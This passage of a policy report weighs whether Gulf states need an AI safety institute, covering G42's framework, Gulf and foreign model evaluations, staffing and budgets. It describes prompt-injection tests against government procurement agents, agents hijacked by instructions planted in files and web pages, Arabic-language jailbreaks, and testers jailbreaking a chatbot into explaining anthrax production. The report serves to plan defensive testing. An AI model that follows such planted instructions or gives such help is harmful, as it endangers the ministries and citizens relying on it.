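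The centre may also be less independent in practice than it is formally. SDAIA's president, Abdullah Al-Ghamdi, was chairing ICAIRE's board when he signed the 2024 agreement with UNESCO for the Saudi government, according to Al Riyadh Daily's *ICAIRE Classified as UNESCO Category 2 Center*.

### G42's safety framework

In February 2025, G42 published its Frontier AI Safety Framework, which mainly covers dangerous capabilities. The company drafted it with help from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, and SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management.

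G42's framework has two capability thresholds, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reproduces. A model crosses the biological threshold if it could enable someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon, or if it could help design new weapons that are substantially more damaging. It crosses the cyber threshold if it could automate powerful attacks that might cause critical damage. G42's press release also mentions autonomous decision-making, but the company's online summary lists autonomy only as a possible later addition.

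G42 then has to give the model a level of protection that matches its abilities, using one four-level scale for misuse and another for theft. At the highest level, the safeguards against misuse should withstand even state-backed attackers. G42 must restrict the model's deployment if it cannot reach the required level of protection against misuse, and must stop developing the model's capabilities if it cannot protect the model well enough from theft.

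A Frontier AI Governance Board oversees the framework, and the four leaders Aletihad named are all G42 executives. G42 promised internal audits, as well as an external review and a transparency report every year. The last of the framework's three phases was due to start after 12 months. Counting from publication, that was February 2026, so it is now reasonable to judge the framework by its reviews and reports.

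The fullest outside assessment of G42 covers only its written policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies on 65 criteria. G42 came third with 24%, behind Anthropic with 34% and OpenAI with 33%, and the median was 18%. Its best area was governance, at 38%. The assessors have a conflict of interest because they work or worked for SaferAI, which had helped G42 write the framework. They disclosed this and published their reasons for each score.

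They found that G42 made too few commitments to share its evaluation results and did not justify its assumption that its testers would try as hard as a real attacker. These weaknesses matter more here than the ranking because they give outsiders little basis for trusting a low score.

Company frameworks also leave large gaps. The Technology Innovation Institute, which builds the Falcon models, promised in 2024 to publish a framework, but Stelling and colleagues list it among six developers that had not. MBZUAI and HUMAIN are not among the 12 companies either. A ministry that relied on developers' published policies would have one for G42's models and none for Falcon, K2 or ALLAM.

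### How much of an institute's work is already covered

The table compares the four with the main functions of an AI safety institute.

| Function | UAE test lab | SDAIA framework | ICAIRE | G42 framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Not among its six areas | Needs the results but sets no tests | Not among its listed functions | Yes, for biological and cyber risks in G42's own models |
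| Research on how to test | None announced at launch | None | Possible under its research mandate | Limited to G42's needs |
| Standards and guidance | Applies existing standards | Yes, for the whole kingdom | Recommends policy, mainly on ethics | Covers one company |
| International exchange | None announced at launch | Drew on foreign frameworks | Yes, through UNESCO | Drafted with METR and SaferAI |

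There is plenty of guidance, and ICAIRE has international contacts, though not mainly with model testers. The gap is in the first two rows. Only G42 has committed to dangerous-capability evaluation, and it tests its own products.

### One agent, two kinds of test

SDAIA's framework gives the example of a government agency whose staff use a language model to draft memos and reports. A person checks every output, and the model handles no sensitive information. Gowling WLG notes that all eight risks in the example are rated medium.

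Suppose instead that a ministry wants an agent to help with purchasing. The agent reads bids, looks up suppliers' records, ranks the offers and sends emails. It can also run code on a computer inside the ministry's network.

A lab like the UAE's could find many faults in such a system. Testers could hide an instruction in a bid that tells the agent to rank that supplier first, then count how often the agent follows it. They could ask the agent for a rival's sealed price, compare the model's files with the developer's originals, and check whether the agent can send an award letter without an official's approval. If the system fails a test, the ministry knows what to repair.

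Even if none of 500 hidden instructions works, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence, and real attackers may think of tricks that the testers did not.

Certification would also not establish what the agent could do if an attacker took control of it. To find out, the ministry would need a dangerous-capability evaluation of the underlying model. Testers would build a closed copy of the ministry's network, reduce the model's tendency to refuse, and see whether it could get from the purchasing computer to a server with citizens' records. By Stelling and colleagues' criteria, they should also repeat the tests regularly and have independent outsiders check the results.

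Suppose attackers send the agent 5,000 documents with hidden instructions in a year, and one in 1,000 succeeds, so they take control of it five times. If the model can then reach the server in 40% of those cases, the ministry should expect two serious breaches a year, compared with one every 20 years if it can do so in 1%. Agents in the two scenarios would be equally good at resisting hidden instructions and could carry the same certification mark.

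SDAIA's scale would also give very different results. A large leak of sensitive data counts as catastrophic in impact. A ministry that assumed such a leak was rare would score the risk at 4, or medium. With the weaker model, the chance of at least one breach in a year is about 5%, which gives a score of 8, or high. With the stronger model, the chance is about 86%, which gives the maximum score of 16. The ministry might respond by removing the agent's ability to run code or moving the agent to a separate network.

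A dangerous-capability evaluation also misses some problems. It would not reveal that the agent gives away sealed prices, because doing so takes no hacking skill. If a ministry could afford only one kind of test for a routine agent, certification would usually be the better choice. The capability evaluation becomes more valuable as agents get wider permissions and when the same model is available to people outside the ministry. For example, a model's knowledge of pathogens makes little difference to purchasing, but it matters a great deal if anyone can download the model.

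### Extending the lab or starting afresh

The UAE's lab could also evaluate models for dangerous capabilities. This would be practical because tens of thousands of agents probably run on far fewer models. If 30,000 agents ran on 30 models, each capability evaluation would be relevant to an average of 1,000 certificates. The lab would also learn from its certification work which models the government depends on most, whereas a new institute would have to ask. Testers would still need to examine agents with unusually powerful tools separately, because tools can increase what a model can do.

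The Council would also be well placed to act on the results, since it already coordinates the UAE's response to cyber threats. When attackers used AI against Britain's welfare department in late 2026, the AI Security Institute briefed the prime minister, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. In the UAE, the same organisation could both test models and handle attacks.

Extending the lab has drawbacks, though. A target of tens of thousands of agents a year rewards speed, so a team that spent six weeks on one model could look unproductive and might lose staff whenever the certification queue grew. The lab's commercial red-teaming software can look for weaknesses in an agent, but testers would have to design much of a capability evaluation themselves. The lab's supplier, Open Innovation AI, also sells a platform for developing and running AI, so the lab may have to certify agents that run on that platform.

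Covering biology would be even harder, because the Council would need a partner such as a university or public health laboratory. A lab that covered only cyberattacks would still be useful, but it would do less than the British institute.

The certification mark could also cause confusion. Developers apply for the mark because they want to pass, but measuring what a model can do does not produce a pass or fail. Strong hacking skills may be acceptable in a model that defends a closed network but not in one that the public can download. If the lab used a single mark to report both certification results and capability measurements, officials might take "certified" to mean "harmless".

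A separate unit within the Council could avoid most of these problems if it had its own staff, budget and reports. The choice between extending the lab and founding an institute would then be mostly about where to house the team. Such a unit would fit Araujo and colleagues' description of an AI safety institute about as well as the British institute does inside its department.

A new body would be free of the certification queue and the lab's suppliers, and it could give biology equal weight from the start. Reporting failures by state-owned developers might also be easier, although a new agency under the same Cabinet would not be independent just because it was new. These advantages seem too uncertain to justify creating one before the UAE has tried the cheaper option. The lab could begin with one cyber evaluation of an open-weight model that ministries already use, and publish its method.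 If the Council could not protect a small team's time for this work, the case for a separate institute would be much stronger.

Saudi Arabia has less to build on. SDAIA has the framework and the audience, and ICAIRE has a suitable legal form but a different mission. The National Cybersecurity Authority may be the most natural host for cyber evaluations, since its *Draft of AI Cybersecurity Guidelines* already covers generative and agentic AI. SDAIA could then tell organisations to use the authority's test results when they rate the likelihood of an attack. The kingdom would still have to build the testing team, whichever organisation hosted it.

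## Is there enough for a Gulf institute to test?

Models built in the Gulf are less capable than the best American and Chinese ones. Critics of a Gulf institute can therefore argue that the most serious risks come from other countries' models, which British and American testers already examine. On this view, an institute in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh would either study local models that are too weak to be dangerous or repeat foreign tests with less access and experience.

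Whether there is enough for a Gulf institute to test depends partly on its access to models, which would differ between domestic, foreign open-weight and closed American ones. It also depends on how the two countries use AI, because a mediocre model with access to a ministry's files can do damage that a better model in a chat window cannot.

### Models built in the Gulf

The most capable Gulf models come from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi. In September 2026 it launched K2 Horizon, a family of six models with 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters. MBZUAI (2026) announced that the release includes the weights, code, training data and methods.

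The best independent comparison comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on many developers' models and combines the results into an index. The largest K2 Horizon model scored 47 at launch, 30 points more than its predecessor, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). Two days earlier, Artificial Analysis (2026) had given Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 66, its highest score so far.

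Artificial Analysis then made its index harder. On version 4.3, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first with 53, and some Chinese open-weight models scored 40 or more. Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B* gives K2 Horizon's later score as 31, apparently on the same version. K2 Horizon was thus about 20 points behind the top score both times.

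The other Gulf developers are much further behind, at least with the models MBZUAI tested for *Jais 3* (2026), its technical report on an Arabic version of K2 Horizon. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed.

| Model | Developer | Command-line tasks | Fixing software bugs | Office work in Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais 3, 375B | MBZUAI and partners | 73.8 | 70.2 | 64.1 |
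| Falcon-H1, 34B | Technology Innovation Institute | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| ALLaM preview, 7B | Saudi Arabia's ALLAM project | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (open-weight) | Alibaba | 86.1 | 80.8 | 82.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | OpenAI | 88.0 | 77.4 | 96.4 |

The comparison puts Falcon and ALLAM at a disadvantage because both are much smaller and older than the 375B model, and the Technology Innovation Institute has since released other models. Still, a model that fails nearly every command-line task will not break into a network by itself. The objection is right for these two models, and a short check of each new version would be enough.

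K2 Horizon is harder to dismiss, partly because MBZUAI is improving its models quickly. K2 Think V2, released in January 2026, correctly answered 9.5% of the expert-level questions in Humanity's Last Exam, according to the model's page from MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models (IFM). Seven months later, K2 Horizon correctly answered 32%.

The gap to the leading models also varies by subject. IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8* lists the model at 87.3% on graduate-level science questions, close to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 91.1%, but at 8.6% on research-level physics, about half of Sonnet's 16.9%. An overall score is therefore a poor guide to whether a model could help someone produce a pathogen.

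MBZUAI's own safety results mostly concern refusals. *K2 Think V2* (MBZUAI, 2026) reports that the model scored above 97% in three broad areas of safety and 83% in a fourth, which covers privacy, personal data and physical safety and which MBZUAI labelled a "Critical" risk. The model also refused 89.5% of requests to write exploits, meaning code that takes advantage of a software flaw. SecurityWeek's *UAE's K2 Think AI Jailbroken Through Its Own Transparency Features* describes how outsiders broke the safeguards of the first K2 Think soon after its release.

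MBZUAI ran 88 sets of chat tests on K2 Horizon and published the results in the technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026). The largest model scored 97.6% on refusing plainly harmful requests but 76% on refusing to assist cyberattacks, its weakest result for directly harmful requests. The testers tried each fixed prompt once, and they warn that an attacker who adapts to the model's answers would probably do better.

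High refusal rates are less reassuring for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because anyone who downloads it can retrain it to stop refusing. The risk then depends on what the model can do, and MBZUAI published much less about that. *K2-Horizon* puts help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons outside its scope, along with deception and persuasion.

Defenders of the objection can reasonably reply that K2 Horizon adds little danger because a would-be attacker can already download a stronger Chinese model. This is probably true for cyberattacks, but it is only an assumption for biology, since K2 Horizon comes close to stronger models on science questions. A Gulf institute could check it cheaply by running K2 Horizon and two or three leading open-weight models on the same dangerous tasks. If K2 Horizon came last on every task, the institute would stop testing there.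 The check needs little equipment, since IFM's instructions show how to run the largest model on one server with eight Nvidia chips.

Foreign institutes could do the same, but they have little reason to spend time on a model that is neither the strongest available nor widely used in their own countries. A Gulf institute would also have a better chance of seeing the next K2 before its release, which is valuable because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. K2 Horizon's technical report, which contains the safety results, is dated November, two months after the weights came out.

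MBZUAI's openness also creates an opportunity for research. The university has published 380 checkpoints, which are copies of its models saved at different points in training. Testers could measure hacking skill or knowledge of pathogens in a series of checkpoints to see when each ability appeared, then look at the training data from that stage. Most developers never release the material needed for such a study. Anyone could do this one, but a team in Abu Dhabi could also ask the people who trained the models.

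### Foreign models that anyone can download

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and a government can learn a lot about them without their developers' help. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and one week later the British and American institutes published a joint evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

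Moonshot planned to release the weights by 27 July, so the testers probably used a hosted version. They noted that the hosting arrangements limited them to some of their cyber tests. Public weights would have removed that limit.

One of the tests was a simulated company network with about 20 computers. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The testers gave each model initial access to the network and let it use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. GLM-5.2, which was the best open-weight model for cyberattacks in June, reached step 11.

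The average makes Kimi K3 look safer than it is. It completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, and UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone directs it and gives it a way in. The two best American models finished six and seven times out of ten. With only one success in ten attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could be between about 2% and 40%, at 95% confidence. Real networks may also be harder to attack, since the simulated one had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

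The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. In the most serious outcome, the attacker can run any code they choose on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the most capable models did for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

A security official in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh could read all this for free. The official would learn that criminals can now download a model that sometimes completes a simple network attack by itself, and that the best closed models are much better at it. Repeating the same tests in the Gulf would add little beyond a narrower range of uncertainty. A Gulf institute would have to test something else, and there are several things worth testing:

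- **Local targets.** The simulated network was an office network. Gulf states depend heavily on desalination plants and oil facilities, and a Gulf institute could build practice versions of the control systems they use.
- **Other dangers.** The Kimi K3 evaluation covered only cyberattacks.
- **Adapted models.** Companies and ministries often retrain an open-weight model for their own purposes. *Jais 3* cites earlier research showing that even harmless retraining can weaken a model's safeguards, so a foreign evaluation of the original may not hold for the adapted version.

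Testing adapted models is the most clearly local of these jobs. MBZUAI made Jais 3 by training the finished K2 Horizon models further on Arabic and English. British testers might examine Kimi K3, but they are unlikely to examine a version that a Saudi bank has retrained.

Gulf governments also cannot be sure that foreign results will keep coming. The American center has stopped publishing, and neither Gulf state belongs to the international testing network. Results also go out of date quickly. By October Moonshot had a successor to Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Artificial Analysis (2026) scored at 46 on version 5 of its index. The leading closed model scored 58 and the best models with public weights scored 32. An official who relied on the July evaluation of Kimi K3 would soon have had to guess how dangerous the next open-weight model was.

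This is an argument for being able to run a foreign test quickly when nobody else has published results. It does not require the Gulf to evaluate every Chinese release, and an institute that tried would spend most of its time confirming British findings.

### Closed American models

The most capable models are American and closed, so an institute needs the developer's cooperation to test them properly. In the Kimi K3 evaluation, for example, British and American testers used the American models with system-level safeguards switched off to measure their maximum capabilities. By default, a Gulf institute would be using the public versions, which have those safeguards on.

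The institute's results could then be badly wrong. When a user sends Claude Fable 5.1 a request that triggers a safety warning, Anthropic's default setting passes the request to an older Claude model. In Artificial Analysis' ordinary tests, the older models produced about 4% of the output. In a test of hacking tasks the share could be far higher, and the institute might report the older model's skill as the newer model's. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* shows that the same kind of fallback is the default for Fable 5.2, which leads the company's current index with a score of 65.

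Money is a smaller problem. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, so ten attempts at the simulated network, each using 100 million tokens, would cost between $8,000 and $40,000 before discounts. But an institute can only buy access to models that developers are selling, and in June 2026 the model at the top of the index, Claude Fable 5, was unavailable (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

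Buying power is the Gulf states' most obvious means of persuading an American developer to offer more. If the UAE bought AI services for 80,000 federal employees at a hypothetical price of $1,000 each per year, it would spend $80 million a year, or 0.4% of the revenue of a developer with annual sales of $20 billion. That might be enough to get a contract clause that lets government testers use a version with fewer safeguards, but it seems unlikely to get them access to an unreleased model, particularly if the developer worries about leaks.

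Hosting gives the UAE a different kind of leverage. The planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi needs land, power and permits, and the government could in principle attach conditions to later phases. But hosting the campus does not give the UAE access to the models that run there, and the Americans designed the security rules for these sites to keep outsiders away from the models. Demanding access would also risk the UAE's favourable export treatment, because Washington might regard such access as a leak.

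Either state could instead make testing a legal condition of selling a model in its market. Such a law would fit the UAE's public call for mandatory testing. The EU can impose conditions like this because companies do not want to lose its market. But a developer could more easily postpone a launch in the Gulf than in the EU, and Gulf governments are keen to have the newest models.

However, testers outside government can also get pre-deployment access. Anthropic invited Artificial Analysis, a private company, to evaluate Claude Fable 5.1 before release. Developers presumably give early access to testers whose results they find useful, and a new Gulf institute would have no results to show them. It should therefore expect no early access in its first years, and its founders should not justify its budget by promising any.

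This would be a serious weakness in an institute meant to warn the world about new American models, but it matters less for one meant to protect the Gulf states' own governments. A ministry needs to know what a model can do before connecting it to its own systems, and it can delay that step until the model has been released and tested. A contract that gives testers deeper access after release would therefore provide most of the protection that pre-deployment access could.

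A Gulf institute would also run different tests from those abroad. American and British testers can establish how good a model is at hacking in general, but they have no reason to find out what it could reach from inside an Emirati ministry with the permissions the ministry has given it.

### AI agents in government

The UAE's exposure is growing quickly, regardless of how capable its own models become. The government has a two-year plan for AI agents, and MBZUAI is training 80,000 federal employees to work with them. Saudi Arabia is introducing AI into transport, logistics and other critical sectors, according to *Saudi Arabia's AI ambitions put human oversight in focus* (Hussain, 2026).

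In October 2026 the UAE opened a laboratory for AI agents in public services, separate from the Cyber Security Council's test lab. It helps ministries develop services, tests them with the public and approves them before launch, according to Al Bayan's *حكومة الإمارات تطلق مختبر تطبيق الذكاء الاصطناعي المساعد في الخدمات الحكومية* (2026). It is also meant to draw up rules for safe and responsible use, but most of its checks concern readiness and user experience. Another of its aims is to speed up launches. An agent could pass because applicants found it quick and polite, even if an attacker could take control of it with a forged document.

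MBZUAI's own research shows this is a real danger. For *K2-Horizon*, MBZUAI gave four models the same tools and ran each through 311 tasks in isolated test environments. Of these tasks, 254 were malicious, either because the user asked for something harmful or because someone had planted harmful instructions in a web page, file or tool output. The table shows how often each model avoided giving usable help with the harmful goal.

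| Model | All 254 malicious tasks | 40 tasks with planted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| K2 Horizon, 375B | 58.3% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.7% | 40.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 65.4% | 40.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 71.6% | 55.0% |

K2 Horizon therefore gave usable help in 25 of the 40 tasks with planted instructions. It did better when users stated a harmful purpose in ordinary language, and worse when the harm lay in an action such as changing files. It refused 30% of direct requests to do something malicious with a file system, compared with 85% for GLM-5.2. *K2-Horizon* attributes this to shallow safety training, which taught the models to recognise dangerous words better than dangerous actions.

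MBZUAI concluded that a person should approve an agent's important actions, and that the agent's power to run code and change files should be restricted. MBZUAI's results do not support unattended use of any K2 Horizon model. Developers are rarely this frank, and the conclusion is awkward for a government that wants agents to work with little supervision. MBZUAI promotes the smallest model for uses that include public services, but it has not said that ministries run K2 Horizon agents unattended.

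Choosing another model would prevent only some of these failures. GLM-5.2 gave usable help in 18 of the 40 tasks with planted instructions, compared with 25 for K2 Horizon, and with so few tasks the difference could be due to chance. Limiting what the agent can do protects the ministry whichever model it uses. An institute that tested the AI agents that governments actually use could find out which permissions cause the most harm. That depends at least as much on the ministry's systems as on the model's rank in an index.

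A Gulf institute could add a lot to the MBZUAI tests. The testers ran each task only once, an older OpenAI model graded most of the results, and nobody played an attacker who studies the agent and tries again. With a few weeks and a copy of a ministry's system, an institute's testers could repeat the tasks, grade the results more reliably and play that attacker. They would produce evidence that no foreign institute is likely to collect.

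The 32-billion-parameter K2 Horizon avoided giving harmful help 59.1% of the time, about as often as the largest K2 Horizon. But it completed only 66.7% of harmless tasks, while the largest completed 86%. *K2-Horizon* attributes part of the smaller model's apparent safety to lack of ability. If a ministry replaces such a model with a more capable one that refuses no more often, successful attacks will probably increase, so each upgrade needs a new test.

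Some of this testing does not need an AI safety institute. The new public-services laboratory could require a pass from the Cyber Security Council's lab before launch. A small specialist unit could then run capability evaluations and test the most powerful agents against skilled, adaptive attacks.

### Safety in Arabic

The evidence is mixed on whether AI safeguards are weaker in Arabic, which might seem to be the Gulf's strongest argument for its own testing institute. Developers train and test safeguards mainly in English, so a model that refuses a dangerous request in English might answer it in Arabic.

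Abed, Khan and colleagues (2026) report the most worrying result in *Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS*. They wrote 801 Arabic prompts covering eight kinds of harm and eight ways of attacking a model, tried them on seven models and had people rate the answers. Most of the models failed on half of the unsafe prompts, and some of the largest gaps involved weapons and illegal drugs. The models included ALLAM, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old, so the failure rates may not apply to current models.

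An earlier claim that models are much less safe in Arabic than in English has not held up well. When MBZUAI and its partners repeated the underlying test for *Jais 2* (2026), people checked a random sample of the answers and found that the automated judge had wrongly marked many safe ones as unsafe. The Jais developers had an interest in a better score for their own model, but in *ASAS*, Abed and colleagues independently found that automated judges did much worse than people at rating Arabic answers.

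*A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two languages directly, using a Jais model and ALLAM. Attacks succeeded 57.2% of the time in English and 54.8% in Arabic, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 292 attempts in each language, the test could not rule out that the success rate in Arabic was up to about 6 points higher or 10 points lower. The average also combined opposite effects, as the Jais model produced offensive content less often in Arabic (58.9%, against 76.7% in English) but harmful content slightly more often.

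*SalamahBench* (2026) found that safety in Arabic varied substantially between models, kinds of harm and varieties of the language. A tester who used only formal written Arabic could miss failures in spoken dialects. However, *SalamahBench* relied on automated judges, so some of the variation may come from the grading.

Local knowledge also matters for refusals. MBZUAI tested whether models refuse harmful requests about Emirati institutions, people and infrastructure. Out of 200 requests, K2 Horizon failed to refuse about one, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each failed to refuse about eight. MBZUAI suggests that the foreign models did not recognise some of the requests as harmful. But the test includes requests about members of the royal family, and foreign and Emirati developers might disagree about which of those a model should refuse.

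For government work, ordinary mistakes in Arabic may be a bigger problem than failures to refuse. For *Jais 3*, MBZUAI wrote 220 office tasks based on documents from Arab institutions and compared models' scores on them with their scores on a similar English test. Of the 21 models that scored above zero on at least one of the tests, 18 did worse in Arabic. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, scored 81.8% in English and 69.5% in Arabic. The Arabic tasks were not translations of the English ones and may simply have been harder, though GPT-5.6 Sol did better on them. Even so, a ministry that chose an agent by its English scores could get more mistakes in Arabic than it expected.

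This evidence shows that nobody can predict how Arabic will affect a particular model's safety without testing it, not that Arabic makes models more dangerous in general. The tests also need people who speak the relevant dialects to check the grading. That gives the Gulf states an advantage, but they share it with Egypt, Morocco and every other Arabic-speaking country.

Arabic testing is also the most useful service a Gulf institute could offer foreign developers. An attacker can write in whichever language gets past the safeguards, so a weakness in Arabic endangers users everywhere. An American developer that declined to share an unreleased model with an untried agency might be more willing after the agency had found Arabic failures in the developer's released models and reported them privately. The institute could start this work with ordinary customer access, and it would soon learn whether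 developers found the results useful.

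## Could a Gulf institute find the staff?

To test government AI agents and Arabic safeguards, an institute needs people who know how to attack models, and few people anywhere do. AI companies can also outbid governments for them. An institute in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh would recruit from the same small pool as MBZUAI, the Technology Innovation Institute, G42 and HUMAIN, so it might slow Gulf developers by taking their engineers.

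The British institute recruits well despite its pay. Apart from senior leaders, its staff earn at most £145,000 a year (about $195,000), and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In its job advertisements, the institute promises early access to several developers' unreleased models, direct influence on government and freedom to publish. A Gulf institute could pay more, but it could not promise early access in its first years. People who have turned down millions may care more about that access than salary.

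### The jobs and who could do them

Evaluation engineers build practice networks, connect models to tools and run the tests. They also have to work out whether a failed attempt is due to the model or to a fault in the test software. Australia's new institute asked engineers for at least three years' work with frontier AI systems, or five for senior posts, according to *Join the founding team*, a recruitment guide from the Australian non-profit Good Ancestors. The Gulf has some people like this, including researchers at MBZUAI, who already test agents in much the way an institute would.

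Cyber specialists decide which attacks are worth testing and whether a model's success would matter on a real network. The British cyber team builds simulated networks and hacking puzzles and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, according to the AI Security Institute's August 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*. Cyber is probably the Gulf's strongest area, since both states already have national cybersecurity bodies, but their staff would still have to learn how to get a model to perform at its full ability.

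Safeguard testers try to make a model do what its developer has forbidden. The New York Times watched four of them work on a chatbot that had refused to explain how to make anthrax. They used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it complied. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, a job advertisement for more testers, lists research experience with language models and publications at leading machine-learning conferences as qualifications. The UAE has researchers with that background, though most probably work on other subjects.

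The biology post would be the hardest to fill. The specialist has to judge whether a model's answer would help someone in a laboratory, and the institute has to trust that person with the answer. Gulf universities and public health laboratories employ biologists, and G42 has committed to biological tests of its own models, but there is little public evidence of people there who combine expertise in biology and model testing. The British government also announced £100 million for a separate AI biosecurity laboratory in October 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

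An institute also needs a few people with clearance to read secret material, such as intelligence about what attackers are trying to do. The Gulf's security agencies have cleared staff, but few of them are likely to have tested AI models.

### What other institutes spend

The table compares five institutes. The New York Times reported the main British and American budget figures, and Hürriyet Daily News reported the latest British increase. The Australian figures come from Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget*, the Canadian budget from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), and the Singaporean budget from Weatherall's *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (2026).

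| Institute | Government money | Testing so far |
|---|---|---|
| UK | £360m, plus £120m announced in October 2026 | More than 30 models by the end of 2025 |
| US | About $10m in 2026 | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models |
| Canada | C$50m over five years | Joint tests, mainly across languages |
| Singapore | About A$11m a year | Tests of agents and of models in several languages |
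| Australia | A$29.9m over four years, with A$3.5m in the first | Began testing with partners in its first month |

Britain's AI Security Institute is the only one whose staff numbers are easy to find. The New York Times put its workforce at roughly 100, but the institute counts more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams. Most offers to technical staff are between £65,000 and £145,000. A mid-level tester on £110,000 costs about £128,000 including the pension contribution, so 100 would cost £12.8 million a year. Dudley-Nicholson gives the institute's annual budget as A$120 million, or roughly £60 million. Technical staff would then take up about a fifth of the budget, and a Gulf government that budgeted for salaries alone would be badly short of money for computing and research.

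Canada has a dedicated office for policy and international work but relies on others for most of its research. The National Research Council carries out government projects, 13 of which the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute had started. CIFAR, a research body, funds outside scientists. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reported that CIFAR awarded $2.4 million in 2025. The institute published its first blog post, on what evaluators should disclose, in July 2026, about 20 months after the government created it. Outsourcing research means the institute needs to hire fewer people, but it may take longer to develop its own expertise.

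Singapore's budget for AI safety testing may be smaller than Weatherall's figure. The country's institute draws on the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which has a $50 million grant for all its work on trust technologies, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us*. If the grant is in Singapore dollars and lasts five years, it comes to S$10 million a year, or about A$11 million. Weatherall's figure may therefore be the budget for the whole centre.

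Australia's institute had a small first-year budget, enough to employ 14 people at A$250,000 each if it spent nothing else. It has still hired staff who previously worked at the British institute and Google DeepMind, according to *AI Safety Forum*, a July 2026 speech by Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology. The speech announced tests of frontier models but gave no results.

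The public record does not show which institute has published evaluations with the fewest staff, because the Canadian, Singaporean and Australian accounts don't include headcounts. Budgets are a rough substitute. The American center, which costs about $10 million a year and also has its parent agency's support, has published its own dangerous-capability evaluation. Canada and Singapore each spend around $7 million or $8 million and have concentrated on agents and languages, often in joint tests.

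A country can contribute to a joint test with even less. In February 2025, researchers from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, took part in one on how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The Australian government did not announce an institute until nine months later. Kenya also took part in the test. A Gulf team could probably do useful work on Arabic with the people already available, but evaluating dangerous capabilities would need more money and more specialised staff.

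### The Gulf's supply of specialists

*The new playbook for AI leadership* (Ray, Pan and Brens, 2026), an Atlantic Council assessment that Google supported, describes the UAE's pool of AI talent as small but highly skilled. It reports that the UAE ranked 22nd of 24 countries for concentration of AI talent and 20th of 20 for AI literacy. These low ranks are hard to interpret because the lists are short and the countries left out may do worse. The UAE looks better on research, ranking 14th in 2025 for papers accepted at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. An institute that needs a dozen good testers depends more on the quality of the best researchers than on the national average.

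MBZUAI is the obvious place to recruit, from both its students and the staff who train and test its models. New graduates would lack experience, but they might not need decades of it. Xander Davies was 25 when The New York Times watched the British team he leads. An institute could hire two or three experienced testers and train graduates alongside them, perhaps with help from staff on loan from abroad.

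HUMAIN's chief executive says that 40 PhD researchers working in Saudi Arabia built ALLaM (Ismail, 2025, *Humain to launch ALLaM, 1st fully locally-built Arabic AI Model*). This is some evidence of local skill, but the claim comes from the company and doesn't include the researchers' nationalities or specialisms. Training a model also takes different skills from attacking one. The number is more useful for estimating what share of a developer's staff an institute might take. If an institute needed 12 technical staff and hired them all from that team, HUMAIN would lose 30% of the people who built its main model.

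An institute could avoid some of this competition by recruiting elsewhere in the region. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, urges Gulf states to train their own specialists and to draw on talent from Egypt, Jordan, Syria and Iraq. Recruits from those countries would be particularly useful for grading answers in Arabic dialects that few people in the Gulf speak. The Gulf states could also share specialists with one another.

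### What 15, 40 or 100 people would cost

The following estimate is for a national institute in either state. It uses invented but fairly generous assumptions:

- Four in five employees are technical and cost $300,000 a year each, including housing, insurance and other benefits. That is about 75% more than a mid-level British tester. Other employees cost $120,000.
- The institute rents servers with eight Nvidia chips each, at $3 per chip per hour, or about $210,000 per server each year. The three teams rent two, eight and 40 servers.
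- They also buy 50, 200 and 600 test runs on closed models. Each run costs $40,000, the highest estimate above for ten attempts at the simulated company network with Claude Fable 5.2.
- Offices, secure rooms, travel and outside experts add 25% of staff costs.

| | 15 people | 40 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 12 | 32 | 80 |
| Staff costs | $4.0m | $10.6m | $26.4m |
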